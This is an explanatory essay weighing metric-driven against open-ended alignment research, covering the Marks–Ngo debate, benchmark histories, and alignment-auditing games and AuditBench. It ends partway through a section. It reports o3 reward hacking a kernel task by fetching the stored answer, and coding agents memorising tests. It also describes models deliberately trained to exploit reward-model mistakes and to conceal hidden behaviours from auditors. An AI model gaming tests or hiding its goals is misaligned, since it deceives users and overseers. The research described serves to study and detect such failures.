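# Should alignment research be run as engineering with measurable targets or as open-ended science?

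## What are the two ways of running alignment research?

Alignment research is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend, even when nobody is checking. Some researchers want to run more of it like chip design, where engineers agree on a numerical measure of progress and compete to improve it. Others doubt that anyone understands the problem well enough to choose that measure, and prefer a field in which researchers trust their own judgement, disagree with one another and back different ideas. The most direct debate between the two views was a public exchange in August 2025 between Sam Marks, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, and the alignment researcher Richard Ngo. Their positions are closer than this contrast suggests, since Marks proposed one metric for one subfield, and both men think a bad metric is worse than none.

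### A model that cheats on its tests

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes an alignment failure that takes little theory to understand. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor. A scoring program timed the kernel and compared its output with a correct answer computed beforehand. o3 submitted code that searched the scorer's running program for the stored answer and returned it. The code also switched off a synchronisation step that the timing relied on, so the kernel appeared to finish almost instantly. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

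Researchers call such behaviour reward hacking. In older examples the system usually had no model of what its designers wanted, so one could attribute the failure to a lack of ability. o3 could say what the user wanted and worked against it anyway, which is why METR calls it misalignment. On another task METR told the model, in several wordings, to solve the problem as intended or not to cheat, and it still cheated in most runs. The rate depended heavily on the task. METR detected reward hacking in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs across one large collection of tasks, and in every run of one task from another collection.

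The problem has persisted since that model. *SpecBench* (2026), a set of 30 programming jobs from file parsers to operating-system kernels, documents coding agents that memorised the visible tests in lookup tables instead of building the software the tests were meant to check.

The kernel case illustrates most of the terms used in the dispute. A metric is a number that people agree to read as a sign of success, here the running time of a kernel whose output matches the right answer. It is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal nobody can measure directly, which for the user was a kernel that would do real work quickly. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, so that different groups can compare their results. Hill-climbing means making small changes one after another and keeping those that raise the score. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking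 its goal once people or systems optimise it. A very clear example is o3's kernel, which recorded an excellent time but was not a useful program.

A proxy can be hard to interpret even when it improves. *EvilGenie* (2025), another test of reward hacking, found that the rate of hacking fell over time among Anthropic's reasoning models, but could not rule out that the behaviour had moved to harder tasks.

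Marks and Ngo disagree about whether researchers should optimize for a score, as the models in these examples do. Such a score would be a progress metric, a number whose improvement a whole research field treats as a sign of progress. Marks calls fields that have one "numbers-go-up" fields. For instance, people who design neural-network architectures try to lower perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, for a given amount of computation.

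### Chip speed and heredity

The two ways of running a field differ in who chooses the target, when they set it, how people recognise success, and what senior people tell newcomers to do.

In processor design, competing companies choose the target together. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit organisation, publishes the suite of programs that buyers use to compare processors, and AMD, Arm, Intel and NVIDIA all sit on the committee responsible for it. For the edition released in May 2026, the committee examined more than 70 candidate applications and kept 38, from which it made 52 benchmarks, up from 43 in the previous edition (SPEC, 2026). The members fix the suite before companies compete on it and revise it when computing has changed.

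Success is then a matter of arithmetic. For each program, the tester divides the running time on an old reference machine by the running time on the new one. If r₁ to rₙ are these ratios for n programs, the overall score is their geometric mean:

score = (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

A processor that runs one program twice as fast as the reference machine and another eight times as fast scores √(2 × 8) = 4, the geometric mean of the two speedups. Church and Alonso (2024) explain in *Emerging trends* that the geometric mean is suitable because the reference machine cancels out when a buyer compares two processors, so it doesn't matter which old computer the committee picked. They report that scores have grown 50,000-fold in forty years, on a scale where a 1978 minicomputer scores 1.

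A newcomer with an idea for a processor can therefore test it by running the benchmark suite, in a simulator if the chip does not exist yet, and seeing whether the score rises.

The industry went through several worse metrics first. One was Dhrystone, a short artificial program on which designers could raise their scores without making real software any faster. Church and Alonso retell a talk in which John Mashey, who helped to found SPEC, recalled marketing staff asking engineers to add an instruction to the chip just to do well on Dhrystone. A commentary in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, traces the metrics from average instruction time through millions of instructions per second to Dhrystone and finally SPEC's suite of real programs. Yearly performance gains rose from 25 to 50 per cent starting in the mid-1980s, and the commentary credits this partly to fair comparison,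 alongside Moore's law. That is an informed practitioner's judgement, and there is no way to test what would have happened without the benchmark. The engineers also started with an advantage, because everybody agreed on what a faster computer was and a clock could measure it. They still needed a representative set of programs to time.

The study of heredity had no such agreement. *How Mendel's Interest in Inheritance Grew out of Plant Improvement* (van Dijk, Weissing and Ellis, 2018) traces Gregor Mendel's interest in inheritance to efforts to improve plants. Mendel crossed pea plants from 1856 to 1863 and found that traits such as seed colour reappear among the descendants of hybrids in regular ratios. He lectured on these results in 1865, published them in 1866 and sent the article to botanists across Europe. *Bicentennial of Gregor Johann Mendel's birth* records almost no response, apart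 from the "mistrustful caution" of the Munich professor Carl von Nägeli.

Charles Darwin never learned of Mendel's work, but in 1864 he heard of similar results from the French botanist Charles Naudin. *The power of stories in Pediatrics and Genetics* reproduces his reply that he did not think they would hold. Darwin saw the return of parental traits in hybrids as "part of a wider law" by which crossing brings back the traits of remote ancestors. If a committee of naturalists had set a target for the field that year, it might well have asked for an explanation of the wider law, and Mendel's ratios would have scored poorly against that target.

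By the 1890s biologists shared a question, how new species arise, but not a standard of evidence. *Weldon, Bateson, and the origins of genetics* (Davis, 2022) describes how two friends from Cambridge fell out over this. Raphael Weldon measured hundreds of wild crabs and held that Darwin's hypothesis raised "purely statistical" questions. William Bateson crossed plants under controlled conditions, saw traits that came in two distinct forms, and concluded that evolution could proceed by jumps. When three botanists rediscovered Mendel's work in 1900, Bateson took it as confirmation of his view. Weldon and his collaborator Karl Pearson thought Mendel's ratios were too good to be true. Weldon pointed out that wild peas often vary continuously from yellow to green, so Mendel's clean categories might be a product of inbred stock.

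One school therefore saw the result as a triumph, while the other thought it was probably an artefact, and they had no score that could settle the dispute. Only in 1918 did the statistician R. A. Fisher explain how the two bodies of evidence fitted together. He showed that many inherited factors of the Mendelian kind, acting jointly, produce the smooth variation that Weldon had measured. A newcomer in 1902 had no common instruction to follow and could either join the Mendelians in Cambridge and cross plants, or join the Biometricians in London and analyse measurements. This freedom had a drawback, since Davis thinks the feud arguably delayed the progress that Fisher's paper later set off.

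### Kuhn's vocabulary

Ngo's side of the argument uses terms from Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science who wrote *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn defines a paradigm as a past achievement that a scientific community accepts as the foundation for its further work. The achievement must be impressive enough to draw people away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty of problems to solve. The word also covers, more loosely, the theories, methods and standards that come with the achievement.

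Normal science is research done inside a paradigm. Kuhn compared it to solving puzzles, because the researcher can expect a solution to exist and knows roughly what one would look like. Revolutionary science begins when a paradigm fails on problems that its users cannot ignore, and it replaces some of the commitments they share. Kuhn held that theories on either side of a revolution are incommensurable, meaning that there is no common measure for comparing them in full.

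A pre-paradigmatic field has not yet had its first paradigm. Its rival schools work from different assumptions and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, spend much of their energy arguing with one another over fundamentals. Kuhn named the study of heredity as a field whose first universally accepted paradigm came late.

In Kuhn's account, normal science gets its shared standard from an achievement, because a paradigm includes a model solution against which researchers judge new ones. Newton's *Opticks* gave students of light examples of good answers. SPEC's committee instead publishes its metrics first, for designs that do not exist yet. Marks and Ngo disagree in large part about whether alignment researchers can do the same before they have a comparable model solution.

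### The exchange of August 2025

In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, posted on 4 August 2025 to the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field, Marks (2025) suggested that researchers who work on alignment auditing should see their job as building tools that raise the success rate of auditing agents on a standard set of test cases. An alignment audit is an investigation of an AI model for hidden or unintended goals and behaviours, and an auditing agent is an AI system that carries out such an audit by itself, using the tools it is given. Marks added that this was the right kind of metric but was not ready, partly because only one high-quality test case for open-ended audits existed. Ngo replied that "numbers-go-up science" is an oxymoron, since great science comes from new concepts that nobody can compare numerically with the old ones. Marks would have a junior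 researcher build a tool, give it to an auditing agent and see whether the agent succeeds more often. Ngo wants junior researchers to feel that their job is to understand misalignment better than anyone else does, rather than improving scores on other people's proxies. In his second reply, Marks wrote that Ngo was largely attacking a view Marks did not hold, because he had never called for metrics in general.

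The misunderstanding was easy to make because it involves three similar questions: whether any metric can help alignment research at its present stage, whether this particular metric (the success of auditing agents on standard test cases) helps, and whether the whole field should follow a single number. Someone can consistently answer yes to one and no to another.

Ngo's "oxymoron" objection applies to any metric, at least where the work is meant to be science. He doesn't object to engineering itself, and gives better cybersecurity as an example of something people should engineer, but he doubts that engineering gets far without a scientific foundation. If auditing scores turned out to be useless, that would not prove him right about metrics in general, just as the failure of the Dhrystone benchmark did not prove that a computer's speed can't be measured.

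Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on the same post, raised a narrower doubt. He called the proposal reasonable, but his largest concern was that the test cases would end up unlike the kinds of misalignment that worry him most, in which case a rising score would mean little. Better test cases could in principle resolve this concern, but not Ngo's.

Marks did not ask for a single number for the whole field. He treats AI control, the study of how to stop a scheming model from doing harm, as a separate field whose researchers can already describe their job in terms of standard test settings. His proposal includes no score for work on new ways of training models.

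## Why would alignment research need a progress metric?

Marks based his case on a comparison with other branches of machine learning, where he finds that researchers know what they are trying to do and how to tell whether it is working. Architecture designers use perplexity as their metric. People who want a system to run efficiently measure its throughput (how much it processes in a given time) and its latency (how long a user waits for an answer). In reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, researchers look for algorithms that earn a higher average reward in standard test environments.

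None of these numbers measures exactly what researchers want. Architecture designers want networks that learn rich representations efficiently, and perplexity is only a proxy for that. Someone could also raise a reinforcement-learning score by building assumptions about the test environments into the algorithm. Marks admits these problems in his footnotes but thinks they hardly matter in practice. Researchers trust perplexity enough to treat lowering it as the goal, and they don't need a panel of senior people to separate real improvements from tricks.

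Alignment researchers have nothing comparable. He illustrates this with an imagined conversation in which a researcher tells an outsider that she wants AI systems to behave as their developers intend. The outsider guesses that she means resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules), but she says that is a related but different problem. The outsider then suggests detecting reward hacking and sycophancy (a model's habit of flattering its user) and training both away. She answers that these are test cases for a general solution. If a method eliminated reward hacking but left sycophancy untouched, she could not say whether that was real progress until she knew how the method worked.

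### Four costs of having no number

Marks lists four problems with working this way. Newcomers don't know what to work on, so the field is hard to grow. Nobody can tell which disputed approaches are proving worth the time or money committed to them, so people argue about it instead. A small group of leaders steers the field, so progress is limited by how many projects they can advise, and their mistakes affect everyone. And researchers can't tell mid-project whether their work is going well, because by default the only feedback is how others receive the paper after publication. Ngo, however, thinks a productive science should look like this.

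A good metric would most help researchers in the middle of a project. If they can rerun a test every week, they can see for themselves whether their method is improving, as long as the test takes few resources to run and they don't tune the method to the test's quirks. Newcomers would benefit too, at least those who want to build tools. The people who build the test wouldn't get this help, and Marks wants them to be experienced researchers with detailed ideas about how misaligned models might arise.

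A metric only partly helps in choosing research bets, because it can rank approaches only if they do the same job. One of Marks's examples is a family of techniques that disturb a model's internal activity, for instance by adding random noise, to make it reveal something it would normally suppress. Each group has tested its technique with its own evaluation, so the results are hard to compare, and a common test would fix that. Marks also asks whether debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems by having them argue against each other, is as promising as interpretability. His proposed auditing score could not be used to settle this, because it measures only how well tools help uncover hidden flaws, and debate is mainly a way to supervise a model's answers.

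A metric would mostly shift deference from thought leaders to whoever designs it. Somebody has to choose the test cases, and everyone who then works to raise the score accepts that choice. When Ngo challenged the proposal, Marks defended it partly by saying that he had thought deeply about auditing, worked at the forefront of the field and was qualified to say which concrete problems might advance it. He may well be right, but he is appealing to the kind of authority that he considers a drawback. A metric does have an advantage over informal steering, because it makes the designer's judgement public. Greenblatt could object to the test cases openly, and a newcomer can beat an established researcher's score without first winning that researcher's approval.

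### Pragmatic AI Safety

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside had made a broader case for metrics in 2022, in a series of posts called Pragmatic AI Safety. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety and had already created several well-known benchmarks. He and Woodside wanted to bring the much larger machine-learning community into safety work. They reasoned that this community is unusually good at solving a problem once someone has reduced it to a small version with an objective score, because many people can then work on it separately and accumulate minor improvements. They offered this as a complement to existing safety research, much of which they thought was too unsettled to absorb many new people.

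The Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics*, which Woodside helped to draft that same year, sets out the requirements for such a score. Performance should start low, so that researchers can see a problem worth solving. There should be one overall number, because people are unlikely to remember a dozen. Humans should not have to judge the results, partly because that is expensive and partly because needing judges suggests that no one has worked out what good performance is. The test should be large enough to detect an improvement of one per cent, which usually takes at least a few thousand items.

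A short calculation shows why size matters. If a method succeeds on a share p of n independent test items, the standard error of its score, roughly the size of its typical random fluctuation, is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A method that succeeds half the time has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points on 3,000 items and about 7 points on 50. The smaller test is too noisy to detect a real gain of one point. Comparing two methods on the same items reduces the noise somewhat, but rarely enough to make a 50-item test useful. Open-ended alignment auditing has even less to test on, with only one high-quality case. An auditing agent can attempt that case hundreds of times, but this gives a precise score for one flawed model and very little evidence about any other.

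Hendrycks and Woodside think designing a metric takes original thought. In their experience, the hardest part of building a benchmark is turning a nebulous idea into something measurable, and most of the remaining work is routine data collection. They advise designers to do research in an area before trying to measure it, and to keep several candidate ideas in mind because most will fail. Even the designers of a successful benchmark may not know why it succeeded. According to the Center for AI Safety, the large number of categories in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, made its scores harder to game, but it took about a decade for anyone to notice. So the kind of junior researcher Ngo has in mind might also eventually design a good metric for misalignment.

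The two proposals conflict over whether tests should change. The Center for AI Safety recommends benchmarks that never need updating, so that scores stay comparable over time. Marks expects auditing tests to change along with AI, because new capabilities and training methods will alter what makes a test informative. A field that follows his advice will find it harder to measure its progress over ten years. Speech-recognition researchers accepted that drawback, and their history is the main precedent for giving alignment research a progress metric.

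### How DARPA scored speech recognition

Early AI research had most of the problems on Marks's list. From the 1960s to the 1980s its main funder was the American defence research agency DARPA, which gave large grants to a few leading scientists and let them decide what to work on. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) reconstructs the period from archives and 45 interviews covering the whole history of the field. Edward Feigenbaum, one of the grant holders, remembered meetings at which 20 or 30 of them helped the agency plan its next year or two of projects. In the 1980s the agency's programme managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work. Grant holders avoided embarrassing one another in front of a manager, who had to rely on signs such as confidence, sweating and nervousness in the speakers.

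Speech recognition had an especially poor reputation. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, had compared its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and most of its funding then disappeared. According to Koch and Peterson, the DARPA programme manager Allen Sears proposed in 1985 that the agency pay for measured results, and his colleague Charles Wayne organised the first competition in 1987.

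The procedure became the common task method. The organiser gives every team the same task and the same data for building a system, in this case recordings with correct transcripts. It fixes the scoring rule in advance and tests the systems on recordings that no team has seen, because a system could do well on familiar recordings just by memorising them. DARPA planned to award the grant to the winner and required every team to share its methods, so that the losers could copy what had worked.

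The usual score in speech recognition is the word error rate. If a correct transcript has N words, and the system substitutes S of them, deletes D and inserts I words that nobody spoke, then

word error rate = (S + D + I)/N

If a system transcribes a 20-word passage and gets one word wrong, leaves out another and adds a third, its error rate is 3/20, or 15 per cent. This is a crude proxy, since losing "not" counts no more than losing "the", and the participants knew that it ignored meaning and importance.

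It still settled a dispute that years of argument had not. Carnegie Mellon University entered a system based on hand-written rules, and the company BBN Technologies entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that learns from data which sounds and words tend to follow one another. Linguists who preferred theory had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". The statistical system won narrowly, to general surprise, and it beat the rule-based system decisively the following year, when five more teams joined.

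DARPA then kept making the task harder. *Resource Management*, an early test, had an artificial vocabulary of 1,000 words. Researchers reached reasonable accuracy on unrestricted dictation by the mid-1990s and went on to broadcast news and spontaneous telephone calls, according to *Statistical Modeling in Continuous Speech Recognition (CSR)(Invited Talk)* (2013). It credits much of this progress to the successive tasks set by DARPA and the National Security Agency. The chart in *History of DARPA speech recognition benchmark*, which covers 1988 to 2003, plots separate tests for read, spontaneous, conversational and broadcast speech, and no single line spans the whole period. A higher error rate on a new test did not mean that the technology had become worse.

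The longest-lived of these tests is Switchboard, a set of American telephone conversations that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used for an evaluation in 2000. *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022) reports a best published error rate of 4.3 per cent, compared with 5.1 to 5.9 per cent for human transcribers. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) shows that neural networks had cut the rate to around 2 per cent on LibriSpeech, a 2015 collection of audiobook recordings.

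These figures overstate how well the machines performed. The researchers who reported the 4.3 per cent result acknowledged that most of the test speakers also appear in the training data and that researchers had tuned their settings on the test set, so the test recordings were not really new to the systems. *Human and Automatic Speech Recognition Performance on German Oral History Interviews* (2022) adds that people sometimes mistook the human error rate on Switchboard for a general human rate. *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030* (2021) observes that further gains on the two leading benchmarks no longer tracked practical value. It notes that systems had passed the human error rate on both several years earlier, although people still understood speech better than machines in most settings.

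A metric that guides a field for about three decades before it stops being useful is a success by most standards. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025) calls new datasets and challenges a catalyst for robust speech recognition over the past 25 years. It is harder to tell how much they sped it up, because computing power and data grew over the same period. Hidden Markov models had existed since the 1960s, but John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's entry, told Koch and Peterson that earlier computers had been too weak to train them. The competition may have revealed an advance that better hardware had already made possible.

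Progress was also easier to measure in speech recognition than it is in alignment, because any competent listener can check a transcript, whereas nobody can check a claim about a commercial AI model's goals against a known correct answer. Marks's auditing proposal avoids this problem by testing on models with deliberately implanted flaws, though real flaws may look different.

### What machine learning gave up

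Benchmarks spread from speech to text and images, and Koch and Peterson argue that they changed how the whole field worked. Papers eventually needed a good score to be accepted at the leading conferences. New researchers could join quickly because they knew what counted as a contribution. Koch and Peterson even argue that AI made its most dramatic progress after researchers gave up control of their own agenda, and largely because they did so. This directly challenges the view that science needs autonomous exploration to advance.

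DARPA took the authority to steer research from a small circle of grant holders by choosing the problems and dividing them into measurable tasks. In the 2010s, that authority increasingly passed to companies such as Google and Facebook. Koch and Peterson report that industry and elite universities now produce most of the benchmarks researchers use.

Their main criticism is that research became concentrated on one method. For about 25 years after the first speech competition, several approaches flourished, including decision trees, Bayesian networks, support vector machines and neural networks. Then in 2012 AlexNet, a neural network, won the ImageNet competition by more than ten percentage points. Its design was close to that of a network from 1989, but training on graphics cards let its creators make it far larger, with 60 million parameters instead of 10,000. Using 90,000 papers from 1993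 to 2018, Koch and Peterson estimated that work on deep learning rose sharply in 2013 while work on the other methods stayed flat. They call the result an epistemic monoculture, a research community organised around one approach and one standard of success.

Benchmarks contributed to this through career incentives. If a paper needs a record score, the safest plan is to slightly modify the current record holder. A method's other strengths then count for less. For example, early machine learning papers often included a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples, so a method that needed little data got credit for it. Tables of accuracy have largely replaced those curves.

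Researchers postponed explanation as well. When Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht accepted a prize at a major conference in 2017, they compared deep learning to alchemy because practitioners understood little about why it worked. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, replied that sticking to methods with a good theory was like looking for lost keys under a street light because the light was better there. François Chollet, a prominent deep-learning engineer, told Koch and Peterson, "we're not doing science here. We're doing engineering."

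Benchmarks coexisted with a variety of methods for a quarter of a century, so the history does not show that they cause a monoculture on their own. Koch and Peterson attribute that variety to peer review and theory, which still provided other standards, and to limited computing power, which kept the methods competitive with one another. They blame the later narrowing on cheap computation and corporate money as well as on benchmarks, and they do not think anyone can answer whether a monoculture is better or worse overall than basic science. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) takes up their argument that current tests especially suit deep learning because its scores rise reliably with scale.

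Neural networks were once an unpopular bet. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls the stigma around them and doubts that the community would have changed its mind so soon without striking results on a benchmark that everyone understood. Hidden Markov models had won over sceptics in the same way. In both cases a shared score helped outsiders overturn expert opinion, so metrics don't always protect the consensus. But the merits of both approaches showed up in accuracy, and the same score would not have helped a method whose main merit was that people could understand it.

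That loss could be serious for alignment. A transcription service can be useful even if nobody knows how it works, because its customers can check the transcripts. But a developer who wants a model to behave well when nobody is checking has to extrapolate from situations that someone did check, and an explanation of the model's behaviour would make that much less risky. Ngo goes further and says that alignment is a big problem because machine learning researchers chased numbers instead of deep explanations of artificial cognition. Marks answered that reinforcement-learning researchers have gained deep insights into exploration and learning, and that a field can understand its own subject without explaining the psychology of the systems it helps to build. His answer is fair to those researchers, but it leaves alignment researchers to explain the psychology, which may be the part of their work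 where progress is hardest to measure.

### Do AI benchmarks measure what they claim to?

A metric can only help if it measures what people care about. Psychologists call this construct validity and have developed ways to assess it for traits, such as personality, that can't be observed directly. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to AI in *Measuring what Matters*. They started from 46,114 papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, selected 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models, and had 29 experts examine each benchmark's definition of its subject, choice of tasks and scoring method.

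Of the papers, 78 per cent defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. Only 16 per cent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest often could not tell a real improvement from the noise calculated above. About half (53 per cent) gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. These figures depend partly on the reviewers' judgement. In a sample of 46 papers reviewed by two experts each, agreement was moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect). The papers reviewed also run only to 2024, so we can't tell from them whether newer benchmarks are better.

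Choosing convenient test items can bias a score in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score does not predict how well it will perform with larger numbers. About 27 per cent of the benchmarks relied at least partly on items that were easy to obtain.

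*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) traces a related problem to how people use scores. Benchmarks began as a way to evaluate machine-learning systems, and scientists now use them to justify claims that the benchmarks were not designed to support. A leaderboard shows which system predicted best on one dataset under one scoring rule. To conclude that the winner reasons better or is safer, researchers need further evidence that the dataset represents reasoning or safety.

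One defence of benchmarks is that they can steer research well by ranking methods in roughly the right order, even if nobody should take their scores literally. The history of machine learning gives this some support. Test sets were hidden in the DARPA years, but the field later moved to an honour system. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that researchers implicitly promise to train only on the training data, even though the test data are public. Statisticians would have locked the test data away. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* concludes that public benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did."

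*Position* (2026), which argues that machine-learning researchers should value ideas above leaderboard gains, disputes even the rankings. It cites evidence that a model's rank often depends more on the choice of test set than on the method, and that random variation between training runs can exceed the reported gains. These findings fit the past success of benchmarks if large advances, like AlexNet's, hold up on other test sets and small ones often do not. In that case, a rough benchmark could be enough for a field that advances by occasional leaps, but a field that hopes to progress through many small improvements needs a much better one.

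A developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how often it will misbehave, and a correct ranking of audit tools doesn't show this. Marks wants the auditing score to guide research, but he also expects that good results on it would persuade AI companies to adopt the winning tools for pre-release audits.

Bean and colleagues single out alignment benchmarks, which made up 8 per cent of the sample they reviewed, as a category that often has contested definitions, and give "harmlessness" as an example. A model that refuses to tell a nurse the lethal dose of a drug might count as harmless under one definition and harmful under another. When a concept has several parts, Bean and colleagues recommend measuring each part separately. The Center for AI Safety gives nearly the opposite advice. It calls withholding an overall average a very bad idea, because researchers are more likely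 to adopt a benchmark with a single number. The researcher in Marks's imagined conversation would have reason to prefer separate scores. If a method eliminated reward hacking but did nothing about sycophancy, an average of the two scores would rise and hide the lack of progress on sycophancy, which is what she most needed to know about.

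## What has been learned from scoring alignment audits?

The auditing score that Marks proposed grew out of a contest between people. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), one group trained a flaw into a model, and other groups tried to find it without being told what it was. Researchers call the contest an auditing game and the flawed model a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists breed for experiments.

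### Four teams and a flawed model

The flaw imitated something that could go wrong in ordinary training. Developers train chatbots partly by rewarding answers that score highly with a reward model, a second AI system that has learned to imitate human judgements. Anthropic's researchers invented 52 mistakes a reward model might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They used artificial documents to teach the model Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models really make these mistakes, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It began to exploit others as well. Nothing connected these habits except Claude's belief that reward models gave them high scores, so the researchers concluded that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. They also trained it never to admit to this aim.

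Four teams investigated the model, three of them with a sample of its training data. The organisers then showed each team one of the odd habits and asked what caused it and which other habits had the same cause. The three teams with training data answered correctly, and the team without it failed. A very small set of documents about reward-model mistakes made the difference. Once a team found them, it could read the whole list there or ask the model for it.

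The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. It used sparse autoencoders, an interpretability tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features people can often recognise, and found training documents that revealed the model's secret. The researchers then found those documents equally well with an ordinary search for text similar in meaning to the team's prompt, which did not require looking inside the model. The interpretability tool did better on a harder query. When the model put chocolate in an omelette, a search for similar text returned only recipes, whereas the active features included some about reward-model mistakes. The researchers switched those features on and off and confirmed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate.

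Anthropic advised against drawing strong conclusions from how the teams compared, since there were only four. The game was also easier than a real audit in one respect, because a developer with a real problem can't count on finding a few documents that explain it.

### Agents as auditors

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025 researchers at Anthropic therefore gave the same game to AI agents. A single agent with chat, data-search and interpretability tools solved it 13 per cent of the time, and often failed because it settled on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent.

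They built two other agents at the same time. One wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher had named, and in 88 per cent of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other held hundreds of probing conversations at once and uncovered seven of ten implanted behaviours, though a person still had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

For measurement, the important thing about an agent is that it can start again from the same state as often as anyone likes. Researchers can give it a tool, take the tool away and compare:

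value of a tool = success rate with the tool − success rate without it

In the July experiments, interpretability tools and data search raised the success rate most. Marks thought this might be the strongest evidence so far that interpretability was becoming useful for alignment. But the evidence came from one flawed model, and the researchers had also developed the agent on that model, which Marks calls "a massive no-no". Auditing tests are unusually easy to spoil this way because nearly all the work is thinking of the right hypothesis, and a developer who knows the answer can unintentionally nudge the agent towards it.

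### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, including Marks, supplied many more test cases in *AuditBench* (2026). They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model made by Meta, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in almost every conversation. Others, such as a slight preference for one country's interests in discussions of foreign policy, appear only in particular settings.

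The researchers implanted each of 14 behaviours by training some models on example conversations in which an assistant behaved that way, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing an assistant that did. Many of these models confessed when asked, so the researchers also trained them to keep quiet. The milder method had a model imitate answers with the confession edited out, while the stricter one also penalised the original confessions. Using every combination of behaviour, implanting method and concealment method produced 56 models. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, before concealment training, models trained on documents confessed on about 51 per cent of test prompts and those trained on conversations on about 9 per cent. The stricter method reduced both figures to 2 per cent or less.

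The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned a target until it had written 25,000 tokens (word fragments) and then submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another model judged whether any guess was right. The researchers ran each of 13 tool configurations 16 times on each of the 56 models, for a total of 11,648 audits.

Black-box tools work only with what goes into a model and what comes out. White-box tools read or alter its internal activity. In a scaffolded black-box tool, a helper model writes up to 100 varied inputs, runs them all on the target and hands the results to the agent. These are some of the overall results from the current version of the paper:

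| What the agent could use besides ordinary conversation | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the default agent) | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion (the target continues raw text) | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling (the target writes the user's side of a chat) | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling (the tool writes the start of the target's answer) | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
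| Summaries from Petri, a separate auditing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering (a push on internal activity meant to make the target honest) | 22.3% |

When Sheshadri and colleagues announced the benchmark in March 2026, they reported about 37 per cent for the default agent and above 50 per cent for the best tools, so the revision left the ranking much the same.

The default rate looks high for models trained to conceal a behaviour. A commenter on the *AuditBench* forum post asked the researchers why and relayed several reasons. Concealment training worked well for some behaviours but hardly at all for others, hiding a behaviour is difficult when the questions are unfamiliar, and allowing ten guesses makes the test lenient.

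How a model acquired its flaw mattered as much as which tool the agent had. Averaged over the tools, agents succeeded in 51.3 per cent of audits of document-trained models with the milder concealment and 22.2 per cent of audits of transcript-trained models with the stricter concealment. On that hardest group, nine of the twelve tools did worse than no tool, and the best tool beat no tool by 2.1 points. Scaffolded text completion led overall because of its results on the document-trained models, where it succeeded in more than 80 per cent of audits. Its average on the transcript-trained models works out at about 31 per cent.

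Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which kind of training best approximates the difficulty of auditing future models. The overall average weights each kind equally, which is a reasonable but arbitrary default. A developer who thought real flaws resembled those in the hardest group would conclude from the same data that none of the tools helps much.

Small differences between tools are also hard to interpret. Each configuration had 896 audits. If these were all independent, the standard error for the default agent would be 1.6 percentage points. But the real uncertainty is larger, because the 16 audits of each model share whatever makes that model easy or hard. If all 16 always ended the same way, there would be only 56 independent results and the standard error would be 6.4 points. Comparing tools on the same models removes some of this noise. The scaffolded tools' lead of at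 least 16 points over the default agent is probably real, but a lead of two or three points is weak evidence of how a tool would do on new models.

The researchers partly avoided developing and testing their tools on the same models. They tuned the tools on 12 of the 56 models, using quick checks instead of full audits, but the published averages cover all 56. The paper's main example of sparse autoencoders helping is one of those 12, a model that is sceptical of AI regulation. The default agent discovered the scepticism in one run out of 16, and the agent with sparse autoencoders discovered it in eight.

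### The tool-to-agent gap

Before running full audits, Sheshadri and colleagues tested each tool on its own by applying it to a flawed model and asking a judge who knew the hidden behaviour whether the tool's output pointed towards it. Several tools passed this test but did not improve the agent's success rate in the full audits. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three causes.

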